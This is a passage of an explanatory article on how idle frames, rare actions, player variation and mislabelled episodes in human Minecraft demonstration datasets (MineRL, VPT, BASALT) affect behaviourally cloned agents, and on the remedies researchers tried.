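# Heterogeneity and noise in human Minecraft demonstration datasets

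## What are these datasets, and how does an agent learn from them?

Minecraft is a video game set in a randomly generated three-dimensional world of blocks, which players dig up, carry and place. Researchers have used it to test artificial agents since the 2010s, and many of those agents learn from demonstrations. A demonstration records the screen images and the keyboard and mouse input at each moment while a person plays. Players stop to think, wander off, differ in skill and understand the same instruction differently, and an agent trained on their recordings picks up some of this along with the useful behavior.

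The game runs at 20 ticks a second, and a recording holds one image and one action for each tick. An action is all the player's keyboard and mouse input during that tick, which may be none. A minute of play contains 1,200 actions, most of them routine. Getting a single log from a tree takes about 60 consecutive actions, all of which hold down the left mouse button.

Minecraft has no single objective. In *MineRL*, Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) point out that players set their own subgoals. However, the game's 371 items depend on one another in a strict order. Players turn logs into planks and planks into a crafting table, where they can make a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe mines stone, a stone pickaxe mines iron ore, and only an iron pickaxe can mine diamonds. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) timed experienced players along this sequence. The players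 took a median of 50 seconds to get a crafting table and 2.3 minutes to get stone tools. Fewer than half of them made a diamond pickaxe within 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions.

### Behavioural cloning

The plainest way to use such recordings is behavioural cloning. A neural network looks at what was on the screen and predicts the action the person took; the trained network is a clone. Training adjusts the network so as to push down one number, the loss. For a single recording Baker and colleagues write it as a sum over frames:

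L(θ) = Σₜ −log π_θ(aₜ | o₁, …, oₜ)

Here oₜ is the image at frame t, aₜ is the player's action at that frame, and π_θ is the probability that the network, with adjustable weights θ, gives to that action after seeing the images so far. A frame adds 0 to the loss if the network gave the player's action a probability of 1, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave 0.01. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, still defines cloning this way, and *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) uses a variant in which the network predicts several upcoming actions at once.

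The formula has no term for whether the action was a good one. Suppose that 100 recorded frames look alike to the network, each showing a player in front of a tree, and that the player chops in 80 of them and does nothing in 20. The network reaches the lowest possible average loss per frame, 0.50, only by giving chopping a probability of 80% and doing nothing a probability of 20%. If it gave chopping a probability of 99%, which would be better for collecting wood, its average loss would be 0.93. In general, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies in the data. Real networks can tell many frames apart by what came before, so the calculation is never this simple, but training always pushes the network to match whatever the player did, including pauses and mistakes.

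Every frame also counts the same, however much it matters to the task. AIcrowd (2021), the platform that hosted the BASALT contest, published a simple clone for a task in which the agent must make a waterfall, but the clone did not make any. The organisers attributed this to players spending most of their recorded time walking around the hills and only a tiny fraction pouring water. That is plausible, because in recordings from the following year an average waterfall episode (one attempt at the task, from spawning to quitting, dying or running out of time) lasted 84 seconds, or 1,680 frames, and emptying a bucket takes one click. But the organisers did not test this explanation, and according to the same page the clone was also handicapped by having no memory, so it could not tell whether it had built a waterfall it saw.

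In the 2022 contest, a team called voggite applied this idea by giving rare actions more weight in training, and its agent did much better on the waterfall task than the organisers' clone (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*). The team also hand-coded how the agent should change its behaviour after certain actions, such as pouring the water, so we cannot credit all of the improvement to the reweighting.

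A low loss doesn't guarantee good play, either. The network trains on situations that players got into, so a small mistake can put it in a situation that no player recorded. *Physical AI* attributes success to whether the demonstrations cover the states that the agent meets when it acts. When Baker and colleagues trained their model on web videos, its loss on a separate set of recordings by paid players started to rise after 7 passes through the data, yet the agent did not get noticeably worse at collecting and crafting things. Counts of what an agent does in the game are therefore better evidence of how well it plays than its loss is.

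### The MineRL and VPT recordings

The MineRL recordings of 2019 came from volunteers on a public Minecraft server run by Guss and colleagues, which players found on the ordinary server lists. Players gave consent on a web page, installed a plugin that logged all traffic between the game and the server, and chose one of six tasks, such as walking to a distant goal, chopping trees or obtaining a diamond. A program could score each task, and players earned in-game currency in proportion to their score. The server also offered free survival play, which had no score. The researchers paid for time spent in this mode to avoid imposing an artificial goal.

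The resulting dataset has over 60 million image-action pairs from 1,002 player sessions. Guss and colleagues give its length as "500+ hours", which fits only loosely, since 60 million frames at 20 per second come to about 833 hours. Parts of the dataset survive in a backup on the Zenodo archive, titled *MineRL 2019 Datasets* (2024).

OpenAI's VPT (Video PreTraining) project hired contractors through the freelancing site Upwork to record themselves playing Minecraft for $20 an hour. It started with ten, picked at random from a day's applicants. Baker and colleagues base their results on about 4,500 hours of this play, which cost around $90,000. (The project spent about $160,000 on contractors in total, because bugs in the recorder spoiled some recordings and others were made for ideas that the project dropped.) At first the contractors just played normally. Later they were given specific tasks,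 such as gathering wood or building a basic house, and house-building accounts for about 420 hours. OpenAI has released the contractor recordings.

Players paid by the hour, or in game currency by the minute, earn just as much when they stand still. This is a reason to look for idle play in these data, but it isn't evidence that anyone padded their hours.

Contractor play makes up a small part of the VPT data. Baker and colleagues also searched the web for Minecraft videos, found about 270,000 hours, and kept about 70,000 after removing segments with features such as channel logos or other game modes. Web videos don't record which keys the player pressed, so they trained an inverse dynamics model, which infers the action at a frame from the frames before and after it, and used its predictions as labels. For these videos, aₜ in the loss above is a predicted action instead of a recorded one,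 and the loss gives incorrect predictions the same weight as correct ones.

Both parts are still in use. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a video-generating model on 2,946 hours of VPT video and had an agent, Mirror, follow the videos that model produced. With a second model that learned from the VPT action labels, Mirror obtained a diamond in 5.5% of hour-long episodes. The previous record among agents trained only on recordings was 0.7%, set by Hafner and colleagues' agent, which starts from cloning and then improves by trial and error inside a learned simulation of the game.

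### The BASALT tasks and their judges

BASALT stands for Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks. It was a contest held in 2021 and again in 2022, and its organisers picked tasks that a person can describe in a paragraph but that nobody can easily score with a program. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, set four of them:

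- **FindCave:** explore a plain until you find a natural cave.
- **MakeWaterfall:** make a waterfall in the mountains, then take a scenic "photograph" of it by ending the episode at a good viewpoint.
- **CreateVillageAnimalPen:** fence in a pair of farm animals next to a village house.
- **BuildVillageHouse:** add a house in the style of the village without damaging the village.

For the 2021 contest, the organisers recorded demonstrations with the MineRL software. AIcrowd lists 40 to 80 of them per task, which is little to learn from. Some demonstrations ran longer than the time the agent would get.

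The 2022 collection is far bigger. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) released it in *BEDD* as 13,928 videos totalling 361 hours. Twenty contractors, all of whom had already recorded Minecraft for other datasets, made most of it between April and July 2022 at $20 an hour. Three members of the BASALT team added some of their own play. Each task has between 85 and 97 hours of video, but the number of episodes varies widely. There are 5,466 attempts at finding a cave, which take a minute on average, and only 778 at building a house, which take six and a half minutes. The organisers' report on the 2022 contest gives a total of "over 600h" of demonstrations, but 361 hours is the safer figure because, at 20 frames a second, it matches the 26 million frames that *BEDD* also reports.

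No program scores the agents, so people have to judge them. A judge reads the task description, watches two videos of different agents attempting the task in the same world, and says which did better. TrueSkill, a rating system for competitive games, combines these verdicts into one score per agent and estimates the uncertainty in each score. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the organisers then put the tasks on a common scale by computing (x − μ) / max(σ, 1), where x is an agent's score on a task, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation across the submissions. The floor of 1 keeps small differences from being magnified on a task where all agents perform about equally well or, as on the 2021 house task, equally badly. An agent's final score is the average over the four tasks.

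In 2022 two expert humans scored 2.43 and 2.17 on this kind of scale. The winning team, GoUp, scored 0.73 with a mixture of trained networks and hand-written scripts. The organisers also fine-tuned the VPT model (trained it further) on the BASALT demonstrations, and the resulting clone scored −0.32. An agent that pressed keys at random scored −1.35. So the clone had learned something, but its score was much closer to the random agent's than to the humans'.

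These scores are relative, so −0.32 does not show how often a clone finds a cave. Ryu and colleagues report success rates instead. A fine-tuned VPT clone found a cave in 27% of attempts, against 95% for humans, and never completed any of the other three tasks. The best version of their own agent, Mirror, reached 91% on the cave and 45% on the waterfall. No learned agent in their comparison completed the animal pen or the house, although scripts have. The agents' percentages are all multiples of one eleventh, and BEDD prescribes eleven test worlds per task, so each rate apparently rests on eleven attempts, and a single lucky episode would raise it by nine points. One or two such episodes could account for a gap of ten or twenty points, but not for the gap between 27% and 95%.

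### Noise and heterogeneity

These recordings have two kinds of irregularity, noise and heterogeneity. Noise is behaviour or labelling that the dataset's makers did not want. For example, Milani and colleagues found a FindCave episode that lasts under two seconds and ends when the player presses the Escape key, probably by mistake. The player finds no cave, so the episode contains nothing worth copying.

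Heterogeneity is variation between players that doesn't come from mistakes. When Baker and colleagues asked contractors to build a basic house in ten minutes, many spent the first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and then stone tools before they gathered any building material. Piling up dirt straight away is an equally valid way to start. The two kinds of player take different actions in new worlds that look much the same, so an agent trained to imitate both learns to do each some of the time.

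Cloning treats the two sorts of variation alike because both appear in the loss as several actions for one situation. A wide spread of actions doesn't prove error, since experts' actions can vary widely too. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) measures this in expert demonstrations for simulated robots. It sorts situations and actions into ten groups each, then checks how often the expert's action falls in the most common group for that situation. The share was 63% for picking up an object and 30% for turning an object in a robot hand.

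Random errors and systematic differences between players call for different remedies, however. If the errors are random and most of the data are good, a method can do well by favouring the most common behaviour. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) criticises earlier work on noisy demonstrations for assuming that good play dominates and that one number describes the demonstrators' expertise. Players who differ in systematic ways do not fit these assumptions. The method in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), for example, favours policies that commit to one action in order to recover what an imperfect teacher meant. The paper acknowledges that this penalises a policy that tries to match varied demonstrations. The problem gets worse when the demonstrators have different goals, not just different styles.

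Some mistakes are worth keeping in the data because human players make them and then recover, and an agent that makes mistakes needs to have seen examples of recovery. When Ryu and colleagues moved from Minecraft to robot and control benchmarks, their demonstrations came from expert programs and had too little variety, so they had to add examples of recovery deliberately.

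## Why do cloned agents stand still, and does deleting idle frames help?

The most common action in human Minecraft play is the null action, in which the player presses no key and leaves the mouse alone. Baker and colleagues found that it makes up 35% of frames. Early in the VPT project, clones took it far more than the players did, often in over 95% of frames. An agent that idles in 95% of frames plays for three seconds of every minute, compared with 39 seconds for a person.

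People idle for many reasons. Baker and colleagues mention waiting for something in the game to finish, pausing between actions and getting a glass of water, but they don't report how much of the 35% each reason accounts for. A player who has finished a task may also wait for the time limit. In *TaskFrame*, Wang, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on about 100 hours of the VPT contractor recordings. The player presses no key in 54.7% of those frames, a figure that ignores mouse movement. If both counts describe similar play, the player only looks around in about a fifth of all frames.

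### How 35% can become 95%

A clone that exactly matched the players' action probabilities after any history would also idle 35% of the time. The extra idling must come from errors, but a few can cause it because idle frames come in runs.

An illustration with invented numbers shows how. Suppose that an active player starts an idle run with probability s at each frame, and that an idle player ends the run with probability e. In the long run the player is idle for this share of frames:

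idle share = s / (s + e)

With s = 0.027 and e = 0.05, the idle share is 0.027 / 0.077, or 35%. An idle run lasts 1/e = 20 frames on average, or one second. Suppose a clone starts idle runs with the same probability as the player but ends them with a probability of 0.0014 instead of 0.05. Its average idle run lasts 714 frames, or 36 seconds, and its idle share is 0.027 / 0.0284, or 95%.

The loss penalises this mistake only in frames where the player resumes, which make up just 1.75% of the recording in the example. A rule that always repeats the previous frame's choice between idling and acting would be right in 96.5% of frames, but an agent that followed it would never move again after its first idle frame.

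Researchers call this the copycat problem, inertia or causal confusion. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) gives the example of a self-driving car that meets a pedestrian. An expert brakes at once, but the clone tends to repeat its last action, because in the recordings the last action usually predicted the next one. The loss is low on both the training data and held-out recordings, and the fault only shows when the clone drives.

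*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) measured the effect in six simulated environments, where clones that saw past observations tended to repeat their previous action. A training method that reduced the repetition also raised the reward in all six. In one, a simulated walker, the average reward rose from 592 to 1,296.

VPT's clones can still copy their past actions, even though they receive past images but not past actions as input. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that clones commonly learn to infer their past actions from past images. In Minecraft this should be easy for idling, since a view that has not changed for several frames strongly suggests that the player is doing nothing.

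*Pixels to Play* (Yue, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a cloned agent for Roblox and MS-DOS games. Players often hold a key for many frames, so a network that sees past actions can score well by copying them. The agent did well on recorded data but played poorly. Hiding its past actions improved its play, but the researchers judged this by watching, so there is no figure for the improvement.

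Hiding past actions from a model can also keep it from learning some human behavior. In the racing game Need for Speed, a player may shift into gear at any point in the countdown before the race, and becomes more likely to do so as the countdown runs. Yue and colleagues note that a model can't learn this pattern if it can't see its earlier actions. Access to past actions also doesn't always ruin a clone. Wang and colleagues' agent receives its own recent actions, and it killed its target animal or zombie in 51% of attempts, against 15% for a VPT clone. But the two agents differ in many other ways, including that Wang and colleagues' agent also receives an explicit goal.

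It is well established that clones can copy their last action and that this can make them play badly. But it is a conjecture that copying caused VPT's 95% rate of null actions, because Baker and colleagues observed the excess without testing where it came from. They did test another source of null actions, the way the network picks its keys.

### Null actions that no player took

Baker and colleagues began with a factored action space, in which the network decides on each key separately, and on the mouse separately from the keys. In their example, half of the players move forward and attack, while the other half move left and drop an item. Each of the four keys is down half of the time, so a factored model can do no better than press each with a probability of 50%.

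The model then releases all four keys in (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16, frames. At 20 frames a second this happens more than once a second, although no player in the example does it. If the mouse is also still, the result is a null action. Each of the two combinations that players use also comes up in only 1 in 16 frames. The other 13 combinations are mixtures such as moving forward and left while dropping an item.

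A joint action space avoids this by treating each combination as a single choice. But twenty keys and buttons, with 11 possible mouse movements along each of two axes, give about 127 million combinations. The last layer of the network alone would need around 500 billion weights, a thousand times as many as the whole VPT model.

Baker and colleagues therefore dropped combinations that make no sense, such as forward together with back, and split off the mouse. Their network makes one joint choice that covers all the keys and whether the mouse moves. If it does move, a second choice picks one of 121 movements. The joint choice has 3³ × 10 × 2⁴ × 2 + 1 = 8,641 options. (The paper prints 8,461, apparently with two digits swapped.)

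They compared clones with the two action spaces on data from which they had deleted every null frame. The factored clone still took far more null actions than the joint one. The data had no null actions to imitate, so these null actions must have come from the model. But the two clones collected and crafted at fairly similar rates, so the extra null actions did little damage, possibly because they are scattered. In the four-key example, two null actions in a row come up only once in 256 pairs of frames, whereas a copycat can stand still for half a minute.

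The factored space can also add only a limited amount of idling. If players always did something, the frequencies of the separate keys and mouse movements would add up to at least 1, and a factored model that reproduced those frequencies would do nothing in at most 1/e of frames, or 37%. Players actually idle in 35% of frames, which raises the limit to 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.37, or about 59%. So independent keys can't produce a 95% idle rate without some further error, such as copying.

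Later agents avoid the choice between 127 million options and independent keys. Yue and colleagues' model picks keys one at a time, taking earlier picks into account. This lets it represent any mixture of combinations, but part of the network has to run once for every key. Baker and colleagues had suggested this approach as future work, and Wang and colleagues also use it for keys and mouse buttons.

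### Deleting the idle frames

To stop their clones from standing still, Baker and colleagues deleted null frames before training. For the web videos, this means frames that a model had labelled as null, so any labelling errors carry over into the deletion. They compared four treatments:

- delete nothing;
- delete every null frame;
- delete only runs of 3 or more null frames;
- delete only runs of 21 or more, which is just over a second.

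Baker and colleagues found that deleting null frames generally helped, and that it increased how often the agent crafted every item they tracked. Deleting runs of 3 or more null frames worked slightly better than deleting all null frames or only the long runs. However, early experiments had favoured deleting every null frame, and they had already trained their largest models that way when further tuning changed the ranking. They didn't have the computing power to retrain those models, but they recommend the 3-frame rule for future work.

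Each of these results comes from a single training run. Baker and colleagues argue that deep learning tends to vary little between runs, but *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (Kanervisto, Karttunen and Hautamäki, 2020) had found the opposite. In that project, the choice of when to stop training could by itself move a clone's average score from 9.5 to 13.1. The project used a much simpler network and a score that grows steeply with progress, so VPT's results may well be steadier. Still, a "slightly better" result from one run is weak evidence for 3 frames over 21, particularly as the ranking had already changed once. The finding that deletion helps at all is better supported, because all the crafting rates rose together.

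The shortest gaps may be worth keeping because some of them separate the two clicks of a double click. In Minecraft's inventory screen, a double click gathers all items of one kind into a single stack, and VPT records it as attack, no attack, attack. If the mouse stays still, the middle frame is a null action, and deleting it turns the two clicks into one long press. The 3-frame rule keeps such gaps and still removes almost all of the idling. In the invented example above, 99% of idle frames belong to runs of 3 or more, but only 72% belong to runs of 21 or more. Baker and colleagues don't offer this explanation, and it remains untested.

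Deleting null frames also removes useful waiting. A player who stands beside a furnace until the iron is ready is playing well, but in the recording this looks the same as a player who has left the keyboard. If every null frame is deleted, a clone with a joint action space has no examples of waiting to learn from, and training pushes the probability of waiting towards zero.

Deleting idle frames also breaks the continuity of a recording. Removing a ten-second wait puts the frames before and after it next to each other, so animals jump to new positions and iron finishes smelting instantly. A clone that remembers past images learns from these jumps but never encounters them when it plays. Kanervisto and colleagues avoided this problem because their network processes one image at a time. They had found that past images made their agent worse. They also mention that, because they had removed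 actions such as walking backwards from the data, a network with memory would have seen the player move backwards without pressing anything.

Deleting idle frames still became common practice. Milani and colleagues remove null actions from the 2022 BASALT recordings in their example training code, citing the VPT results. They report no comparison with the idle frames left in, so they are assuming that deletion helps on the BASALT tasks.

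### Rare actions that decide the task

Deleting idle frames does little to make rare actions more common. Removing 35% of the frames would increase the share of every remaining action by a factor of about 1.5. The single click that empties a bucket in an average waterfall episode would go from 1 frame in 1,680 to about 1 in 1,090.

Kanervisto and colleagues ran into this in the 2019 MineRL contest, where agents had to work towards a diamond. Their pure clone came fifth among 40 participants. The contest software let agents craft an item in one step, without using the menu. Crafting was still extremely rare, even after the team discarded every frame in which the player took no action. In the diamond recordings, the player attacks in 51% of frames, while most of the individual crafting options appear in between 0.01% and 0.03%, and some in even fewer. At 0.01%, an action appears about once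 every eight minutes. The VPT recordings have rare actions too. In the part that Wang and colleagues used, players switch to another item in their quick-access bar in 0.3% of frames, and use or place an item in 3.5%.

During the contest, Kanervisto and colleagues tried the two standard remedies for imbalanced data. They gave rare actions more weight in the loss, and they discarded frames that contained only common actions. Neither improved their results. By contrast, the voggite team had success with reweighting on the 2022 waterfall task, though it had also scripted part of its agent's behaviour. Kanervisto and colleagues publish no scores for their attempts, so it is hard to tell whether the remedies themselves failed or only their implementation of them.

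A cruder fix, letting a script do the crafting, did raise the scores of three agents, by 30%, 37% and 92%, all statistically significant. So the agents could already gather what they needed, but lost points because they did not craft at the right time. All three were trained with the same code and settings, so the gap between 30% and 92% is another reason to be wary of results from a single training run.

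Rarity doesn't explain everything, though. Crafting a wooden pickaxe makes up about 0.01% of the data, yet the clones consistently gave that action a probability of over 50% when they had the materials. But the researchers saw them reliably gather wood and make a crafting table, then rarely place it, even when they needed it to continue.

The loss depends on how often players take an action in a given situation, and an action that is rare overall can be nearly certain in the right situation. The network must be able to recognise that situation. Kanervisto and colleagues fed the inventory contents directly into the layer that picks the action, which probably made the right moment for a pickaxe easy to recognise.

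According to Shah and colleagues, the 2021 BASALT clone learned to go near waterfalls but typically did not create any. The organisers blamed the rarity of pouring water, but the pickaxe result suggests that rarity alone does not explain the failure. The clone may also have been unable to tell the moment to pour from other moments spent on a hillside.

### What newer agents do with idle and repeated actions

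Clones of players in other games can also idle too much. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained a clone on videos from more than 1,000 games, with the player's gamepad visible on screen. When they used all 71,000 hours, the model predicted the null action too often, as VPT had. They then kept only segments in which the player presses a button or moves a stick at least half of the time, which left 55% of the data. Filtering whole segments avoids some of the damage done by deleting single frames, because the frames within a kept segment still follow one another and short waits survive, but it also removes long waits, whether or not they had a purpose.

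*Lumine* (2025), from ByteDance, describes an agent for the adventure game Genshin Impact that was trained first with most idle actions deleted and later with them kept. The researchers told their paid players not to stay idle for long or switch to other programs, and inspected the recordings. For the first stage of training they still deleted 95% of the idle actions, along with clips in which the camera mostly jitters, which cut the data from 2,424 hours to 1,731. Even if all of the deleted time was idling, these players idled for at most 30% of the recorded time. The last stage uses 15 hours of play with written notes on what the player was thinking. The researchers deleted nothing from this data, so that the agent would learn to wait when it had a decision to make.

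*Game2Player* (2026) keeps waiting as something to learn. Its training set has about 1.56 million examples, and 399,000 of them, or 26%, are waits.

The researchers have published no test of these three design choices against the alternatives. The best evidence on a substitute for deletion comes from *Game-TARS* (2025), another ByteDance agent, which plays Minecraft and hundreds of other games. Its developers object to VPT's method because waiting is sometimes necessary. They also see idling as part of a wider problem of repetition, since over 90% of the actions in their data are the same as the one before. They caused some of the idle frames themselves by asking players to think aloud while playing, because some players stopped moving when they talked.

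*Game-TARS* keeps every frame but gives repeated actions less weight in the loss. The first frame of an action has a weight of 1, and each repeat has half the weight of the frame before it. Twenty idle frames in a row have a combined weight of just under 2, compared with 20 in the ordinary loss, and the frame in which the player starts moving again has full weight. Because no frames are deleted, the network still trains on an unbroken sequence.

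The developers trained the model with and without this change. They tested it in play on three groups of tasks, and on recorded games they checked how often it predicted the player's action:

| Measure | Ordinary loss | Repeats count less |
|---|---|---|
| Success, exploring and handling objects | 44.9% | 46.2% |
| Success, crafting and menus | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Success, combat | 14.5% | 22.2% |
| Correct predictions, all actions | 59% | 47% |
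| Correct predictions, non-repeated actions | 12% | 39% |

With the ordinary loss, the model predicted more actions correctly overall, but mostly because it copied the previous action. It got only 12% of non-repeated actions right. The new weights lowered its overall accuracy but improved its play, as one would expect if copying was the problem.

The gain in combat is large, but the gain in exploring and handling objects is just over one percentage point and could be chance, since *Game-TARS* gives no margins of error for the comparison. The change also applies to every repeated action, including walking and chopping. *Game-TARS* does not report how often either version stood still, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from less idling.

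## What did players do instead of the task, and how did their episodes end?

Busy players can leave bad examples too. In one FindCave episode from 2022, the player makes stone tools and never looks for a cave. Milani and colleagues found it by sorting the BASALT recordings on various measures and watching the extremes. They also found these:

- In 67 FindCave episodes, the player finds a cave but doesn't quit. Instead the player explores the cave, leaves it and looks for others. The names of all 67 files start with the same three words, so this is apparently one contractor.
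- Several players finish a waterfall and then fail to quit. One stares at it for three minutes until time runs out.
- One player falls into a ravine and dies within five seconds of the start.
- One player finds a cave and quits in under three seconds, which is odd but correct.
- One FindCave video runs past the three-minute limit, but its action labels cover only 20 seconds.

Milani and colleagues estimate that tens of the 13,128 episodes in the collection, or less than 1%, are outliers, including the one that a misclick ended in under two seconds. They did not watch every episode, so there may be more. They believe the outliers would not influence training, but still advise users to remove them or check them first.

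### What the success label records

Players ended 95% of the episodes in *BEDD* by hand, and the other 5% ended when the player died or ran out of time. *BEDD* counts every episode ended by hand as a success, whatever the player had done before that.

| Task | Time limit | Episodes | Ended by hand | Ended by death or time-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FindCave | 3 min | 5,466 | 93% | about 380 |
| MakeWaterfall | 5 min | 4,176 | 98% | about 80 |
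| CreateVillageAnimalPen | 5 min | 2,708 | 95% | about 140 |
| BuildVillageHouse | 12 min | 778 | 92% | about 60 |

The label can be wrong in both directions. The misclick counts as a success although the player had no time to find anything. The contractor who kept exploring found a cave in all 67 episodes, but these count as failures and make up about a sixth of all FindCave failures.

The label is even less informative for the building tasks, because a player who gives up on a house and quits gets the same label as one who finishes it. Nobody has published a count of how many houses have a roof or match the village.

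Ryu and colleagues list human success rates of 95% for the cave and the animal pen, and 100% for the waterfall and the house. These rates probably don't describe the contractors. Two expert players each recorded every task in ten worlds for the 2022 contest, and 95% would match 19 successes in those 20 attempts. The contractors' own success rates are therefore unknown.

The smaller 2021 collection has the same problem. Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) describe their team KAIROS's winning agent from that year's contest in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*. They warn that some of the demonstrations do not complete the task, but they don't say how many.

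A researcher could still use the label to filter the data by keeping only the episodes that players ended by hand. This would remove the contractor who kept exploring and the players who stared at their waterfalls, but it would keep the misclick. It would also remove about 60 house episodes, some of which may show good building by slow players. If all of these ran the full 12 minutes, they would total 12 hours, or 15% of the house recordings.

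### Learning when to quit

The label records only whether the episode contains an example of quitting. Agents need such examples because ending the episode is part of the BASALT tasks. In FindCave, for instance, the agent has to end the episode once it is inside the cave.

A player quits at most once per episode, so the FindCave recordings contain only about 5,080 examples of quitting in 6.6 million frames, or one in 1,300. Quitting also ends the episode, so an agent cannot correct a mistaken quit the way it can correct a wrong step.

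Even a tiny error can therefore make a cloned agent quit too early. Suppose the agent quits with a probability of 0.1% in every frame where no player would. This adds only 0.001 to the loss per frame. But a minute of play has 1,200 frames, so the agent has only a 30% chance (0.999¹²⁰⁰) of getting through the first minute without quitting.

Team Obsidian, which came second in 2021, trained its agent on the demonstrations with IQ-Learn, an algorithm that infers an implicit reward from what players did and also trains on the agent's own attempts. According to the contest retrospective by Shah and colleagues, the agent tended to end episodes early, so the team let it quit only when the probability of quitting exceeded a threshold. The team had also deleted every null action from the demonstrations. This made quitting more frequent among the remaining frames and may have added to the problem,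 though nobody tested that.

The threshold has to be low, because players don't quit at a predictable moment. Suppose players quit an average of two seconds after entering a cave, and are equally likely to quit at any frame once inside. Two seconds is 40 frames, so a perfect clone would give quitting a probability of 1/40, or 2.5%, at each frame. With a threshold of 50%, this agent would never quit. A threshold of 2% would let it quit in caves and still prevent it from quitting elsewhere, where the probability is only 0.1%.

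We can also use this example to test the belief that the outliers do no harm. The 67 episodes without a quit are 1.2% of the FindCave episodes. If each ran the full three minutes, they total 3.35 hours, or 3.7% of the 91 hours. That is a small share for learning to walk around and look for caves, and most of it may even be useful, since the player was looking for caves.

However, only the frames inside caves matter for learning to quit, and the share can be far larger there. In the example, the 5,080 players who quit leave about 203,000 frames inside caves. If the contractor who kept exploring spent one minute of each episode underground, that adds 80,000 frames without a quit, or 28% of the new total. The probability of quitting that a perfect clone learns then falls from 2.5% to 1.8% per frame.

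The effect depends on how the agent uses that probability. An agent that samples its actions from the predicted probabilities would quit after 2.8 seconds on average instead of 2, and no judge would mind the delay. With the 2% threshold, the same agent would go from quitting reliably to never quitting.

The true numbers could be better or worse than these invented ones. A network that can track how long it has been in the cave might learn to quit at once, as most players do. But if it misses that moment, it reaches situations recorded only by the contractor who kept exploring, where it is trained to keep exploring too.

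Players who stare at their finished waterfalls cause a similar problem. Three minutes of staring produces 3,600 frames that pair a good view of the waterfall with no action. Deleting null actions removes most of these frames, but the demonstration still lacks the action that ends the episode.

So Milani and colleagues' belief is plausible for most of what a clone learns, but a count of episodes can't support it for quitting. They report no experiment on it. A direct test would be to train the same clone with and without the irregular episodes and compare how often and where it quits. None of the BASALT teams or later projects discussed here has reported such a test.

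The contractors had instructions to quit by opening the game's menu and choosing "Save and Quit to Title". Players press Escape to open that menu, but also to close their inventory. For the agents, pressing Escape ends the episode, according to the 2022 task descriptions that Milani and colleagues reprint. If this holds while the inventory is open, an agent that learned from players to close it with Escape would end its episode by accident. Before training, a researcher can separate the two uses by checking whether a menu was already open when the player pressed the key.

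### How teams got around the problem

In 2021, agents ended their episodes by throwing a snowball. KAIROS used a script for this instead of training a network to learn it from the demonstrations. Goecks and colleagues removed every action except movement from the demonstrations before they trained their cloned navigator, so it could not throw a snowball. They then labelled 81,888 images by hand and trained a classifier to recognise 12 situations, such as standing inside a cave or having a good view of a waterfall. When the classifier predicted with high confidence that the agent was in a cave, the script took out the snowball and threw it.

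On the waterfall task, where scripts also did the building, KAIROS scored 2.81 on the contest's scale, against −0.43 for the organisers' clone. On the cave task it scored −0.23, against −0.26 for the clone. A scripted ending helps only if the agent reaches a cave and the classifier recognises it, and Goecks and colleagues don't report which of these steps failed. Only 1.3% of the labels marked the inside of a cave, so the classifier had few examples to learn from.

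Obsidian had the highest score of any team on the cave task, 1.07. It scored only 0.21 on the waterfall task, but its agent learned to end the episode there without a script. Shah and colleagues say the agent learned to stay near the waterfall and finish because its network had a memory, whereas similar agents without memory moved away. They call this a significant factor in whether an attempt succeeded. The explanation makes sense, since a single image of a waterfall doesn't show whether the agent built it. But the retrospective gives no scores for Obsidian's agent without the memory or without the threshold.

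Goecks and colleagues also had seven people compare their agent, KAIROS, with the human demonstrations, and the results suggest that players were slow to finish. On the waterfall task, the judges rated KAIROS higher for speed, at 28.9 against 18.9 for the humans, with uncertainties of 1.5 and 2.0. Goecks and colleagues attribute this to players taking longer to pick a spot and to signal the end. The quality scores, 26.5 and 24.4 with uncertainties of about 1.5 each, were too close to separate. Players may have taken their time out of care, since the task asks for a scenic picture, but a clone trained on these recordings gets many frames of a finished waterfall for each one in which the player stops.

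*Behavioral Cloning via Search in Embedded Demonstration Dataset* (2023) avoided the question by disabling the Escape key for all the agents it compared on FindCave. An agent succeeded if it spent more than five seconds in a cave within the three-minute limit. This makes it easier to compare how well agents search, but an agent that walks through a cave and out the other side now passes. The researchers also had to handle cases such as agents that dug their own caves, which the contest rules forbid, or died before the five seconds were up.

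Pressing Escape leaves no trace in the recorded video, which is a problem for Mirror because it follows generated videos. Ryu and colleagues therefore trained Mirror's video model to predict a grey screen from the moment the player pressed Escape. On the waterfall task, they treat a predicted grey screen as the agent's decision to quit.

In 2026, Ryu and colleagues still needed a safeguard against quitting too early. They ignore grey screens until the agent has given one second of movement input, enough to walk about four blocks, because the model can falsely predict them at the start of an episode. Recordings such as the misclick might contribute to these false predictions, but the researchers do not trace the cause.

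Their scoring also barely tests an agent's ability to quit. On the waterfall task, reaching the time limit counts as pressing Escape, so an agent that never quits can succeed if it happens to face its waterfall when time runs out. On the cave task, an agent only has to enter a cave or ravine to succeed. Mirror's success rates on these two tasks therefore don't measure how well it learned when to stop.

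### Where one episode ends and the next begins

The end of an episode can be hard to find in the BASALT recordings because the recording software split them into files of at most five minutes. FindCave episodes fit in one file because they had a three-minute limit. Waterfall and animal-pen episodes sometimes overran their five-minute limit by up to three seconds, which produced a second, tiny file. House episodes could fill three files.

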